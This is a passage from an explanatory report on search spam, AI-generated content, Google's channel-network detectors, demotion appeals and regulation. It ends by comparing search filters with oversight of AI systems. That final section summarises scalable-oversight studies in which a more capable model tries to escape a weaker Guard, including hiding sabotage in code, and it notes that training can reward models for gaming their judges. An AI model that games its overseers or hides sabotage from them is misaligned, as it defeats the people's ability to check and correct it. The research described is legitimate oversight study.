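That is close to the 24% that Visokay and colleagues estimated for the web as a whole, though below their figure for English pages. The comparison is rough because the detectors and definitions differ, but it gives no sign that these engines as a group favor machine-written pages, although some retrieval models do in laboratory tests. Copilot may be an exception. The questions were about subjects on which governments and scientists publish a great deal, and results for product recommendations might be worse.

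An AI-generated source can be accurate, and some of those in the study were on government websites. The larger worry is a loop in which a model writes a page, a search engine uses it in an answer, and somebody uses that answer to write another page. One site, a self-described "AI-powered research tool", had 28 AI-generated pages among the cited sources. Grossman and colleagues found that when asked about American politicians, Gemini relied more than ordinary search did on Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by Grok, the AI company xAI's model.

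A loop like this makes agreement between sources less informative. Suppose each page on a topic has a 20% chance of containing a certain error, and an engine goes with the majority of five pages. If the pages are independent, the majority is wrong about 6% of the time. If three of them are rewrites of the same page, the user still sees five sources, but the majority is wrong whenever that page is, or 20% of the time.

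These studies measured only the first half of the loop, in which generated pages end up in AI answers. They did not measure how many new pages people make from those answers, or whether errors multiply as content goes around the loop. A researcher could test this by publishing a harmless invented fact, waiting until the engines repeat it, and then deleting the original page. If the answers still contained the fact months later and cited other pages for it, the loop would be sustaining it.

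Lost advertising income could cause a similar decline even without copied errors. At least half of the pages cited in the AI Overviews that Xu and colleagues collected carry advertisements, so their owners lose income when readers stop at the summary. Xu and colleagues warn that publishers may then produce less original work, leaving the engines with poorer sources. Grossman and colleagues found 21 popular publishers, including the BBC, Reuters and *Nature*, that Gemini never cited in its answers to the main set of queries. All of them already block Google from using their pages in such answers. Companies that pay for GEO, by contrast, want the engines to use as much of their material as possible.

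## 2026: detecting networks of producers instead of single items

Two Google papers from 2026 give the fullest public account of an AI filter working against AI generators. They concern an online video platform, not web search. Neither paper names the platform, but it is almost certainly YouTube, which Google owns. *Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, by Mathur, Liu and colleagues, describes a system that finds and closes groups of related channels. *The Synthetic Gap*, by Mathur, Zhao and colleagues, describes a team of AI programs that investigates such groups.

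### Why checking each video isn't enough

Platforms often catch repeated uploads by hashing, in which software reduces each file to a short code and compares it with the codes of known spam. Perceptual hashing gives similar codes to videos that look alike, so it still works after a spammer crops or compresses a video. But a spammer with a video generator can make a thousand versions of the same story, each with new pictures, voices and wording, and none will match a known code.

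Software can also judge each video by its content, but spammers keep adjusting their videos to stay just short of breaking the rules. A video of a synthetic voice reading a dull story may break no rule. If a dozen channels post four hundred such videos, always uploading at the same minute, the videos almost certainly come from one operation, but nobody could tell that from a single video. Many of the paid articles on Chinese platforms also looked like ordinary recommendations until researchers traced the accounts behind them. Mathur and his co-authors expect little help from watermarks for now.

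### How the system closes a cluster

The Scalable Cluster Termination System (S-CTS) looks for groups of channels, or clusters, that one operator seems to control:

1. A classifier groups related accounts. It uses signals that only the platform has, such as the timing of the accounts' activity and how they use the platform's programming interface.
2. A second classifier scores the content for signs of synthetic production, such as scripts that follow the same template.
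3. The system selects clusters whose accounts are closely related and whose channels also share similar synthetic content.
4. A model condenses each channel's pictures, sound and transcripts into a short text. It also takes into account how fast the channel uploads and how soon it published its first video.
5. A language model reads this summary and rates the channel.
6. If the rating is above a high threshold, the system acts against the channel automatically. If the model is confident that the channel is legitimate, the system drops the case. Human reviewers get the rest.

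The third step makes the system less likely to flag legitimate groups by mistake. Suppose that each classifier flags 80% of spam networks and 5% of legitimate groups, and that their mistakes are independent. A system that requires both classifiers to agree would flag 64% of the spam networks and only 0.25% of the legitimate groups. Missing more spam is reasonable when the penalty is losing a channel, but a spam operator then needs to fool only one of the two classifiers to avoid being flagged.

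The language model in the fifth step is a general one, such as Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which the team adapts with a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA). A language model consists mostly of large tables of numbers, called weights. Ordinary retraining can change every number in a table W. LoRA leaves W alone and learns a correction, which is the product of two much thinner tables, B and A. The adapted model uses

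W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If B has 8 columns and A has 8 rows, together they contain 65,536, or 0.4% as many. The team can therefore train a new correction quickly and cheaply when spammers move to a new video generator. For even faster changes, the team uses automatic prompt optimisation, in which software searches for a better wording of the model's instructions.

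It is still unclear whether this keeps up with new generators. Mathur and his co-authors had too few labelled examples from recent ones, such as Sora and Kling, to test it properly. They call the expected speed of adaptation a hypothesis.

### What the error rates mean

The published results cover the language-model component in three categories.

| Category | Automatic decision | Precision | Recall |
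|---|---|---|---|
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Remove | 95% | 83% |
| Stories read by a synthetic voice | Approve | 93% | 95% |
| Sexual content | Remove | 95% | 68% |
| Sexual content | Approve | 88% | 95% |
| Shock and gore (child safety) | Approve | 72% | 95% |

Of the channels that the model marks for removal, 5% are legitimate. The model also fails to remove 32% of the violating channels with sexual content. It either leaves these to reviewers or approves them by mistake.

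For approvals, recall and precision measure how well the model identifies legitimate channels. A recall of 95% means it clears 95% of legitimate channels without sending them to a reviewer. A precision of 72% means 28% of the channels it clears break the rules.

Suppose the system rates 1,000 violating and 1,000 legitimate channels in the first category. It removes 830 violating channels and about 44 legitimate ones. It approves 950 legitimate channels and about 72 violating ones. Reviewers get the remaining 104, nearly all of which are violating. The software has decided about 95% of the cases and made about 116 mistakes. A person will see those mistakes only if an owner appeals or somebody checks a sample of the automatic decisions.

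The child-safety figure is the most worrying, because for every 950 legitimate channels the model clears, it also clears about 370 that break the rules. Recall is exactly 95% in all three approval rows, so the team probably fixed it there and accepted the resulting precision. This saves reviewers about the same share of work on legitimate channels in every category, but a missed violation does much more harm when children are watching. A stricter approval threshold would catch more channels that break the rules, but it would also require more human review.

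Other YouTube filters may catch some of the channels that S-CTS approves, and the model's decisions eventually expire. But campaigners already complain that YouTube relies on outsiders to find harmful videos. One of them, Franz, told Fortune (2026) that it "shouldn't be up to individual researchers" to point out a few channels that could harm children.

The removal figures may also be worse in ordinary use. Precision depends on the share of tested channels that are violations, which the researchers don't report. In the example above, half the channels were violations. If legitimate channels outnumbered violating ones nine to one, the same model would remove about 390 legitimate channels along with the 830 violating ones, and its precision would fall to 68%. The real ratio is probably lower than nine to one, because the clusters that reach the model are already suspicious.

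The recall figures in the table cover only the rating of content. A network that the first classifier fails to group never reaches the language model, so the whole system's recall is probably lower than 83% or 68%.

Mathur and his co-authors also report an "overturn rate" below 1%, without defining it. If it is the share of channel removals that YouTube later reverses, the error rate could be much higher. Among 10,000 automatic removals at 95% precision, 500 would be mistakes, but the overturn rate would stay below 1% as long as fewer than 100 owners got their channels back. Some owners never appeal, and YouTube says it upholds most of the decisions that owners appeal.

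### Two versions of the results

Google's research site also has an abstract of the S-CTS paper, with a slightly different list of authors. In it, Liu, Orten and colleagues (2026) describe a system "deployed at a major Online Video Platform" and report that it closed 50,000 clusters containing 130,000 channels in six months. The abstract in the posted PDF attributes the results to "test data" and leaves out both numbers, although the PDF still mentions a six-month baseline and operational evaluations.

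The web abstract is probably an earlier draft. It includes one classifier's former name, which the PDF omits, and Google may have removed operational details before posting the full paper. In that case the numbers could well be correct, but the paper has no data to support them.

News coverage varied with the version a journalist had read. Outlook Respawn's *Google AI Spam System Terminated 130K Channels in Six Months* (2026) reported the closures as fact. *The New York Times* also used the figure, according to Schonauer (2026), in *Sick of A.I. Slop?* Search Engine Journal quoted the PDF and concluded only that something like S-CTS "could conceivably be in use".

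If the numbers are right, the average cluster had only 2.6 channels, so it was much smaller than the large "bot-nets" that the paper describes. Assuming that each cluster had at least two channels, at least 20,000 of the 50,000 clusters were pairs.

The web abstract also says the system saved about 83 hours of human review and halved the number of reviews. Spread over 50,000 clusters, 83 hours is about six seconds per cluster, too little time for a person to review one. Perhaps people had reviewed only a small share of the clusters before, or the 83 hours covers a shorter period. The PDF instead reports that average turnaround was 50% shorter than with human reviewers for content and 32% shorter for validating clusters, but these figures don't measure whether the decisions were correct.

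S-CTS would also account for only a small part of YouTube's enforcement. YouTube closed roughly 12 million channels in 2025, according to Creator Handbook, so 130,000 in six months is about 2% of the usual half-year total. Most closures are for spam. In one earlier quarter, for example, spam and scams accounted for 87.2% of the 4.8 million channels removed, according to Google's *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement*. Simpler methods presumably catch the cruder accounts, which would leave S-CTS the networks that are harder to detect.

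### SAFE, an investigator made of several agents

The second paper describes the Scaled Abuse Forensics Examiner (SAFE), which does work that a human investigator would otherwise do. The "synthetic gap" in its title is the time from when a new way of generating spam appears until there is an effective defence against it.

SAFE starts with a suspicious-looking cluster of channels. A root agent, the AI program in charge, assigns work to three others. One examines the content, another looks for unnatural behaviour, and the third maps the connections between channels. The behaviour agent might report that all the channels use the same operating system version and upload within the same five seconds. The root agent checks the others' findings and decides whether the cluster is a coordinated operation.

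An ordinary classifier gives only a score, while SAFE also gives its evidence. A reviewer can check a claim about upload times against the platform's records, but can do little with a probability of 0.93 alone. If SAFE's result is inconclusive, its findings may still save the human investigator some time.

The content agent has two parts. One is a LoRA-adapted model that looks for violations of existing rules. The other looks for violations of the "spirit of the policy", meaning content that defeats a rule's purpose without breaking its wording. This second part uses a language model that is given only a few examples, so it can be applied to a new kind of spam before a large labelled collection exists.

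Such a component could alert YouTube's staff to a loophole, so that they can write a new rule before punishing anybody. The content agent does report gaps in the policies for further review. But the root agent could also count a violation of the policies' spirit towards its verdict, and creators could then lose their channels over a rule they had no chance to read. The researchers don't explain how much weight such a finding carries. Google's web policies leave similar room for judgement, because Google reserves the right to act against any spam practice it detects, including ones it hasn't listed.

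The SAFE paper by Mathur and colleagues lists the measures it will use but gives no results. Accuracy will mean the root agent's agreement with a human analyst, and "increased recall" will mean finding abusive trends that existing classifiers and reviewers would have missed. The other measures concern the time analysts save. *The Synthetic Gap* (Jalali, Wang and colleagues, 2026), on Google's research site, mentions early deployment results that show faster investigations, but it also gives no figures.

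Even with results, these measures would leave gaps. An analyst who reads SAFE's report before deciding may agree with it too readily, so the analyst should judge the cluster first. A count of newly discovered trends also can't show how many SAFE still misses, particularly because a person or another system must first give SAFE a suspicious cluster.

Some coverage connected SAFE to Google's September 2026 spam update. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SAFE uses 4 AI agents to investigate YouTube slop networks*, found little to support this connection. The SAFE PDF is dated 28 May, and its text never mentions Google Search.

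### Networks that outsiders found first

Journalists and researchers still find large networks on YouTube. In December 2025 *The Guardian* reported on more than 150 channels that posted fake videos attacking Britain's Labour Party and had received 1.2 billion views that year (cited in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025). In September 2026 YouTube acted against a network of "ghost creators" a few days after the news site Semafor named the accounts (Tani and Massara, 2026, *YouTube cracks down on 'ghost creators'*).

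These cases aren't enough to calculate recall, but they show that networks can grow large before YouTube closes them. The SAFE paper acknowledges that coordination signals "often have recall gaps".

Google publishes more detail about political influence operations. For the second quarter of 2026, it listed 11 campaigns involving 449 channels with Korean political content, according to *구글, 한국 정치 유튜브 449개 폐쇄⋯5월에만 367개* (Kim, 2026). Google gave each campaign's number of channels and political side, but did not disclose who ran them. A similar list for spam clusters would at least show whether most are pairs or large networks.

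### Honest people with several channels

Many legitimate creators run more than one channel. A cookery teacher might publish the same lessons in English, Spanish and Hindi, using one computer, one upload schedule and a synthetic voice for the translations. To a classifier, these channels could look very much like the "localized variations" that Mathur et al. describe.

The researchers present the focus on clusters as a safeguard because it makes the system less likely to punish an individual experimenting with AI. That is true for someone with one channel, but the cookery teacher is more likely to be punished under this system than under one that judges each channel alone.

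S-CTS targets clusters in which "a certain percentage" of channels show synthetic patterns, but the paper doesn't state the percentage. This matters most for small clusters. In a pair, the share can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so with any threshold of 50% or less, one channel with synthetic patterns is enough to make the whole pair a target. Rating each channel separately in the later steps may protect the other one, but the paper doesn't make clear whether it always does.

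YouTube's general rules already extend a penalty to an owner's other channels. According to YouTube's *Channel or account terminations*, a person whose channel YouTube closes may not use, own or create any other. The ban also covers channels in which that person appears repeatedly or prominently. This makes it harder for spammers to start again, but a false link between two accounts can seriously harm an innocent owner.

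In November 2025 the technology YouTuber Enderman lost a second channel because YouTube had linked it to a channel with three copyright strikes, according to SlashGear's *A Popular Tech YouTuber Was Banned*. Enderman had no apparent connection to that channel, and YouTube later reversed the ban. The case concerned copyright, and nothing suggests that S-CTS was involved. PPC Land reports that YouTube uses both software and people to find related channels and reviews only one appeal per closure.

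The content signals can also mislead. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, 2026) reports that creators who never show their faces say YouTube's campaign against AI-made videos penalises them too. In October 2026 YouTube began testing a milder procedure for some spam violations. *Your favorite YouTube channel could suddenly appear blank* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that eligible owners get 30 days to fix or delete the offending videos before they lose the channel. This gives honest owners time to respond, but it may also give spammers another month of income.

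### Could the same method work on websites?

Google's rule on scaled content abuse already covers operators who hide their scale by using several sites. Under another rule, Google may restrict owners more broadly if they try to get around a penalty by continuing a violation on other sites. Google introduced that rule in November 2022, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Simplifies Policy Circumvention Spam Policy* (2023).

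Finding the owner is harder on the web than on YouTube. Every YouTube upload passes through Google's servers, so Google can see the account, the device and the exact time. Any company can host a website, and someone who owns many sites can register each domain under a different name. Google could look for shared advertising accounts, Search Console accounts, page templates or links, but a careful spammer can avoid most of these.

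Filters would also often link sites that have different owners. Suppose a web agency builds sites for 300 local plumbers, using one template, one server and one management account. A filter could easily mistake them for one operator's sites. If the agency then filled 20 of them with generated pages, the other 280 plumbers could lose their rankings for something they neither did nor knew about.

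## 2023 to 2026: wrongly demoted sites, appeals and regulators

The 280 plumbers are invented, but many real site owners say Google has demoted their sites through no fault of their own. The best-known cases date from September 2023, when Google updated its helpful content system, which scored whole sites.

### The sites that fell in September 2023

After the update, monthly visits to Mountain Weekly News, which reviews outdoor gear, from searches in the United States fell from an estimated 32,000 to 272, according to the marketing company Stan Ventures (2024). The site still appeared for 7,640 search terms, so Google hadn't removed it from the index, but most of its pages ranked too low for anybody to see. The travel blogger William Tang lost 78% of his traffic. PPC Land (2024) reports that his best pages dropped from the top of the results to pages four to seven of the results. Ready Steady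 Cut (2024), an entertainment site, first lost traffic in a single night, then kept losing it month after month. GGRecon, a gaming site, announced in October 2024 that it would close after 13 months of "battling against Google", according to Search Engine Roundtable (2024).

These figures come from site owners and from tools that estimate traffic, and a loss of traffic doesn't prove that Google made a mistake. Better pages may have appeared, or Google may have put something else at the top of the results. Few owners would call their own site unhelpful. But when a whole site drops overnight, a site-wide signal seems a more likely cause than gradual competition.

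Very few of the sites recovered. Many owners had hoped that the March 2024 core update would bring their visitors back, but Search Engine Roundtable found that it hadn't. Google (2024) said that its August 2024 core update took creators' feedback into account and aimed to show more small and independent sites. Of the approximately 400 affected sites that Glenn Gabe was following, 88 (22%) had gained at least 20% between the August update and early November, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2024). A 20% gain is small for a site that has lost nearly all its visitors. It would take Mountain Weekly News from 272 visits a month to 326, about 1% of what it had before. Gabe called full recovery an anomaly, and some of the sites that rose soon fell back.

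### What Google told the owners

On 29 October 2024 Google hosted about 20 of the affected site owners at its headquarters in California. Danny Sullivan, then Google's public liaison for Search, had picked them from more than 13,000 submissions. No press attended, so what is known comes from the owners' notes, many of which Search Engine Roundtable (2024) collected.

Sullivan began by apologising. According to Haynes (2024), one owner, Kim Snaith, quoted him as saying, "There's nothing wrong with your sites, it's us." Pandu Nayak, the Google engineer who had described the company's response to content farms, also apologised, and suspected that the owners were making a lot of great content that Google wasn't showing. But he refused to promise that any of them would recover. Sullivan told them their old traffic would not return, because the whole format of the results had changed since September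 2023. He added that some owners who believed Google had demoted them still ranked second, third or fourth, where a page gets far fewer clicks than in first place.

According to Josh Tyler, who runs the site Giant Freakin Robot, Google's chief search scientist insisted that Google demotes only individual pages and has no site-wide classifier. The site owners replied that they were there because their entire sites had dropped in one night. Both sides may have been partly right, because some site-wide signals remained after Google dissolved the helpful content system in March 2024. A system that scores one page at a time will still demote a whole site if every page's score includes the same number for the site.

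Google picked these sites itself and could check them against its own data, so its apology comes close to admitting about 20 false positives. The update was not a spam penalty, so one could object to that term, and Google says in its guide to core updates that "there might be nothing wrong" with a page that loses rank. The distinction affects which remedies an owner has, but losing 99% of its visitors ruins a site either way.

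### Why outsiders can't calculate the error rate

Outsiders cannot calculate a false-positive rate because they don't know how many legitimate sites Google demoted or how many legitimate sites there are in total. Google publishes no list of the sites it has demoted, and falling traffic is an unreliable sign of demotion. Somebody would also have to visit each site and judge whether it deserved to be demoted.

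The 13,000 submissions are little help in estimating the update's error rate. Google had to filter them for unique domains and legitimate cases, so some were evidently duplicates or weak complaints. Suppose 5,000 came from good sites that the update wrongly demoted. The false-positive rate would be 0.5% if Google's index contains a million good sites, but 0.05% if it contains ten million. Precision, the share of demotions that were correct, is even less certain. Half of the demotions would be mistakes if the update demoted 10,000 sites, but only 1% would be if it demoted 500,000. Any wrongly demoted sites whose owners never wrote to Google would make all of these figures worse.

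Whether a site recovers doesn't show whether Google was wrong to demote it. A site may recover because Google corrected a mistake or because the owner improved the pages, and a site that stays demoted may be a bad one or one that Google demoted by mistake and hasn't restored.

Google could estimate the rate fairly easily by having people grade random samples of demoted and untouched sites without knowing which were which. The 99% precision Google reports for its webspam detectors probably doesn't cover these cases, since the helpful content system wasn't a spam detector.

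### Could everyone have an appeal?

Google gives site owners notice and a right of appeal only for manual actions. Offering appeals more widely may be feasible, although scale is the usual reason given for not doing so. If owners appealed against 1% of the roughly 39 million spam actions that Google reported in the EU for the first half of 2025, and each appeal took ten minutes, reviewing them would take 65,000 hours, or about 65 full-time staff for six months.

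Spammers can appeal too. A language model can write a polite, detailed appeal for a fraction of a cent, so an operator with a thousand demoted sites has no reason not to appeal for every one. If owners appealed against half the actions, Google would need more than 3,000 reviewers. A small deposit, refunded if the appeal succeeds, would deter most hopeless appeals, but it would also deter some honest owners who have just lost their income.

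### Renting a good reputation

Google's site reputation policy bans hosting outside companies' pages to exploit a respected site's ranking, a practice marketers call parasite SEO. Google needs the policy because it presumes that a page matches the quality of its domain, which makes space on a good domain worth renting. The policy mainly concerns larger publishers, and in these cases the site owners did get notices and appeals.

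Google began enforcing the policy on 6 May 2024, using only human reviewers, according to PPC Land (2026). Forbes removed its coupon directory that month, and its Forbes Advisor section lost much of its ranking in September. At first the policy exempted sponsored sections that the host's own staff supervised. Such supervision was easy to claim, as light editing had been under the old rule on automated content. In November 2024 Google removed the exemption, so sections meant to exploit the host's ranking broke the policy regardless of the host's involvement.

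In April 2025 the German media company ActMeraki complained to the European Commission, and European publishers' groups raised similar concerns, according to The Current. On 13 November 2025 the Commission opened an investigation into Google under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law for the largest online platforms. The law requires Google to give publishers fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory access to its search engine, according to SCL's *European Commission launches investigation into potential Digital Markets Act breach by Google* (2025). The Commission can fine violators up to 10% of their worldwide annual turnover.

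Publishers argue that sponsored sections, product reviews with affiliate links and commercial partnerships are a normal part of their income. The Commission took a similar view, describing the policy as affecting "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites and content", according to JURIST's *EU launches probe into Google's anti-spam policy* (2025). The Current reported that the Commission had also seen signs that Google ranked such pages so low that users effectively never saw them. A newspaper can lose a whole source of income this way almost overnight. The test of purpose is also hard on publishers, because anyone who starts a coupon section hopes both to serve readers and to rank well, and a reviewer has to decide which was the main aim.

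Google's Nayak called the investigation misguided and said that spammers pay for space on a publisher's site to trick people into clicking on low-quality content, according to LexisNexis. Someone who sees casino advice on a medical site may trust it because of the site's name. The practice also hurts honest competitors, since a small site that tests its own coupons will rank below a worse one that rents a page from a newspaper. If Google presumes that pages match their domain, it also needs a way to drop that presumption where it is plainly false.

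Both arguments are sound for some pages. An outside company can supply either a useful coupon section that a newspaper's staff maintain or a copied advertisement for cannabis oil, and the policy's fairness depends on how often reviewers confuse the two. Some people thought the Commission was protecting the wrong sites. The content strategist Lars Lofgren accused it of defending large publishers' spam income while ignoring the thousands of independent sites that Google's ranking changes had wiped out.

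### The change of 30 August 2026

In May 2026 Google offered the Commission changes to the policy, according to Singh's *Google offers changes to spam policy to avert EU antitrust fine* (2026). Google announced the resulting changes on 28 August in *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026), two days before they took effect. Manual actions under the policy no longer affect search results for people searching from the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). Google also promised to lift earlier penalties for those users. Everywhere else, a manual action still lowers the offending section in search results or removes it.

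Within the EEA, Google may instead treat the section as separate from the rest of the site. Google then stops presuming that the section is as good as its host, and over time the section ranks on its own merits. Suppose a newspaper's pages deserve 8 out of 10 and a hosted casino section deserves 3. The presumption initially gives the section close to an 8. A manual action could push it down to 0, while separation should eventually bring it to 3.

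Separation makes mistakes much less harmful. If a reviewer misjudges a good cooking section that deserves a 7, the section could lose nearly all its visitors under a manual action, but under separation it would lose only the small advantage it got from the newspaper. But separation hardly deters anybody, because a publisher can rent out a section, collect the extra income until Google notices, and end up no worse off than if it had never tried. Google hasn't said how long "over time" is, and the longer it takes, the more the publisher earns.

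Google also published the criteria its reviewers now use everywhere. Reviewers check whether the section's design and quality match the rest of the site, whether someone takes responsibility for it, and whether the same text appears elsewhere. No single criterion is decisive. A coupon section run with a partner is probably safe if the publisher selects the offers, links to them from its own articles and handles complaints. A business magazine's unsigned article about cannabis oil is probably not safe if it was copied from a marketplace and none of the magazine's sections link to it. Editorial oversight therefore counts again, less than two years after Google ruled that it made no difference.

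Owners can still ask for reconsideration, and in the EEA Google promises quick replies with more detailed reasons. "Eligible" sites can then take the dispute to mediation. PPC Land notes that Google's announcement didn't define who is eligible or say whether the outcome would bind Google. The Next Web's *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday* (2026) says the change covers only manual demotions, not the algorithms that do most of the ranking. When Google announced the change, the Commission hadn't said whether it was satisfied.

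Because of the split, the same page can now carry a penalty in London but not in Dublin. A researcher could run identical English queries from both cities over several months and compare the page's positions. This would show how far the penalty lowers a section's rankings and how quickly separation works.

### The British requirement

In the United Kingdom, which is outside the EEA, the competition regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), imposed a "fair ranking" requirement on Google on 17 June 2026. Google has until 17 December 2026 to comply, according to the CMA's short summary, *Fair ranking conduct requirement*. Google must rank unpaid results, including those in its AI answers, by objective and non-discriminatory criteria. It may not consider whether a publisher buys ads from Google or has kept its content out of Google's AI.

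The CMA's final decision, *Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* (2026), also requires Google to give notice of material changes. If publishers can act to avoid or reduce the effect of a change, Google must announce it at least 30 business days ahead, or about six weeks. If they can't, but the change may shift rankings significantly and Google can explain what it is changing and why, the minimum is 15 business days. Small everyday improvements need no notice.

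The CMA's draft counted any change made for a specific policy aim as material, and gave preventing spam as an example of such an aim. Google wanted this category removed, warning that long delays would expose users to more spam and malware, and the CMA dropped it. Google must still give notice of new spam rules if site owners can act on them. The CMA gives two examples, the site reputation policy and Google's rule against pages that disable the browser's back button. None of the CMA's examples is a spam update like those of 2026. An update that only helps SpamBrain recognise what the rules already forbid gives an honest owner little to act on, so Google could argue that it needs no six-week warning. That would be sensible, because a cheap spam site can repay its cost many times over in six weeks.

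The CMA's *Interpretative Notes in Relation to the Fair Ranking Conduct Requirement* also let Google withhold information that could help people manipulate the results, as well as the proxy signals behind ranking scores. Google may withhold commercially harmful information too, but it must tell the CMA what it left out and why. The CMA attached no such duty to information withheld because it might help spammers, so Google has more freedom where the case for secrecy is hardest to check.

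The right to complain depends on how a site lost its ranking.

| What happened | Does the owner get notice? | Must Google reconsider the case? | Must Google offer outside dispute settlement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual removal from the index | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Manual demotion | Yes | Yes | No |
| Automated spam demotion | No | No | No |
| Core update | Only of the update, if it is a material change | No | No |

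The CMA expects Google to answer reconsideration requests within 14 business days, except in unusually complex cases. Several publishers wanted to be able to appeal automated decisions too, but the CMA limited appeals to manual actions.

Owners whose sites are demoted by an algorithm can only send feedback, which must concern a change's unintended effects on a market, not just one site's ranking relative to another's. If 50 different publishers complain about the same material change within 30 business days of its completion, Google must report this to the CMA, which may then discuss remedies with Google. The September 2023 update would probably have easily drawn 50 complaints. But any talks would have concerned the market as a whole, and Mountain Weekly News would still have had no right to a review of its own case.

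The CMA had also proposed an independent audit at the start, which several publishers supported. Google called it unnecessary and inefficient, and the CMA settled for a plan written by Google, followed by regular compliance reports. The CMA can still commission an outside review if it becomes concerned.

### Secrecy, the leak and the court filings

Anything that helps an honest site owner understand a demotion can also help a spammer avoid one. This problem became more pressing in May 2024, when internal documentation for Google's search systems leaked. The documents named thousands of data fields, including "siteAuthority", which search specialists noticed because Google's staff had long denied using an overall authority score for sites. But the documents didn't show how much weight a field had or whether Google still used it, and Google cautioned against drawing conclusions from incomplete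 or outdated information.

According to Search Engine Roundtable (2025), the judge's September 2025 ruling in the US government's antitrust case describes a ranking model called RankEmbed BERT, which learns from 70 days of search logs and from quality raters' scores. Search Engine Roundtable warns that some statements in the ruling didn't come from Google's staff and may not describe the current system.

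Partial disclosure of this kind probably helps spammers more than owners of demoted sites. An owner who reads that "siteAuthority" exists still can't look up their site's value or find out what would change it. A spammer with 200 sites can change the links on half of them and see which half does better. But secrecy also favors spammers, because they could run such tests without the leak, while an owner with one site can't risk experimenting on it.

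In December 2025 the judge in the court case, Amit Mehta, ordered Google to give qualified competitors some of the data in its search index, including each page's spam score, so that they could build better search engines. The data also includes when Google first saw each page and when it last crawled it. Capstone's *Google Search Remedy* notes that competitors get a single snapshot, and that Google does not have to share its measures of quality and popularity or its ranking technology.

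Google appealed. Its head of Search, Elizabeth Reid, told the court in an affidavit that "Fighting spam depends on obscurity", according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Monopoly Appeal Legal Docs Mention Search Signals* (2026). She feared that the scores would leak from a competitor. Spammers often buy or hack legitimate sites and replace the content, and the scores would show them which sites Google trusts. If one hacked site in five had a low enough spam score for the new pages to get through, a spammer with the scores could break into just that site, instead of an average of five for each success.

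This danger is plausible, but the affidavit contains a prediction, not evidence from a past leak. A single snapshot also goes out of date, and Google can change a site's score after its content suddenly turns into casino advertising.

Public Knowledge (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns for an open internet, argued that the data isn't a trade secret and that the judgment has enough safeguards even if it is. Competitors must meet security standards, accept regular audits and show that they plan to compete. In the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), Mehta sided with Google on one of the safeguards, requiring competitors to requalify every year. The government had suggested audits instead, but Mehta objected that the damage might already be done by the time anyone had a reason to start one.

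Google hasn't shared the data yet. In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the order during the appeal because the sharing was still months away, according to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026). Google can ask again. The appeal court had not scheduled a hearing when the US Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on 21 October.

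Even if Google loses, the scores will go to rival search engines, not site owners, so an owner with a bad score still won't know about it. Google could tell each owner privately, but a spammer could then publish a hundred test pages, check their scores and keep the ones that passed. Google could slow such testing by delaying the scores a few weeks or by sending a warning without a number, and honest owners would still learn that something was wrong.

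Reid's argument for secrecy doesn't apply to error rates. If Google disclosed that 3% of the sites it demoted in an update were good ones, a spammer would learn nothing about how to get past the filter. The CMA's decision requires Google to report how much feedback it receives from publishers, but the metrics described in the decision don't include an error rate.

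## How far the comparison with supervising AI systems holds

Other writers have compared spam with AI, mostly in general terms. Language Log's *Tortured phrases, LLMs, and Goodhart's Law* treats link farms and fake research papers as examples of Goodhart's law, and predicts that language models will remove the odd wording that exposes many fake papers. Issues in Science and Technology's *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* presents the feeble response to email spam in the early 2000s as a warning for people who want to regulate AI. Writers on AI safety have long used keyword stuffing as an example of a measure that stops working once people look for ways to raise it.

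Others compare AI oversight with content moderation on social media. In Tech Policy Press' *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media's Tribulations*, members of the oversight board that Meta created argue that AI companies can learn from content moderation. A former member of Meta's generative AI team writes in Forum AI's *Speed-Running Content Moderation* that AI safety work at Meta felt like rushing through 15 years of moderation decisions.

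Comparing search filters and AI monitors more closely requires combining separate evidence about each, so most of the similarities and differences in this table are inferences rather than published findings.

| | Search filter | Oversight of an AI system |
|---|---|---|
| What the filter measures | Signs that a page is helpful | Signs that output is correct and safe |
| Share that people review | Tiny | Tiny |
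| Bias of automated judges | Some retrieval models favour machine-written text | Many AI judges favour their own model's text |
| Power over the author | Can only rank or remove pages | Can retrain the model or switch it off |
| Why authors game the filter | Profit | Training rewards it |
| Escape from a penalty | A new domain | None for the model, but a banned user can open a new account |
| Harm from one miss | Usually a wasted click | Anything from a dull paragraph to a serious accident |
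| Exact test of quality | None | Exists for some work, such as formal proofs |

### When the author is more capable than the judge

A search engine has too many pages for people to review, but a person with enough time could judge most of them. AI developers also expect output that people can't judge reliably however long they take. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) dates the idea to 2016. One proposed method is debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will point out flaws in the other's case that the judge would have missed.

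Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight fares as the gap in ability grows. They had language models play games in which a "Guard" tries to keep control and a "Houdini", usually the more capable model, tries to get past it. Each model received two Elo ratings, like those of chess players, one for each role. If the Guard's rating is G and the Houdini's is H, the Guard's chance of winning is

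p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Equal ratings give the Guard a 50% chance, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of games.

The researchers expected a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play at all, then rise steadily with its general ability, and level off once it plays perfectly. Skill at a simple counting game followed this pattern. They then ran four games that resemble oversight more closely.

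| Game | The Guard's task | Effect of greater general ability | Oversight succeeds at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the secret killer among the players | Both sides improved, Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | Guards improved, Houdinis didn't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot sabotage hidden in a program | Both sides improved, Houdinis faster | 10.0% |
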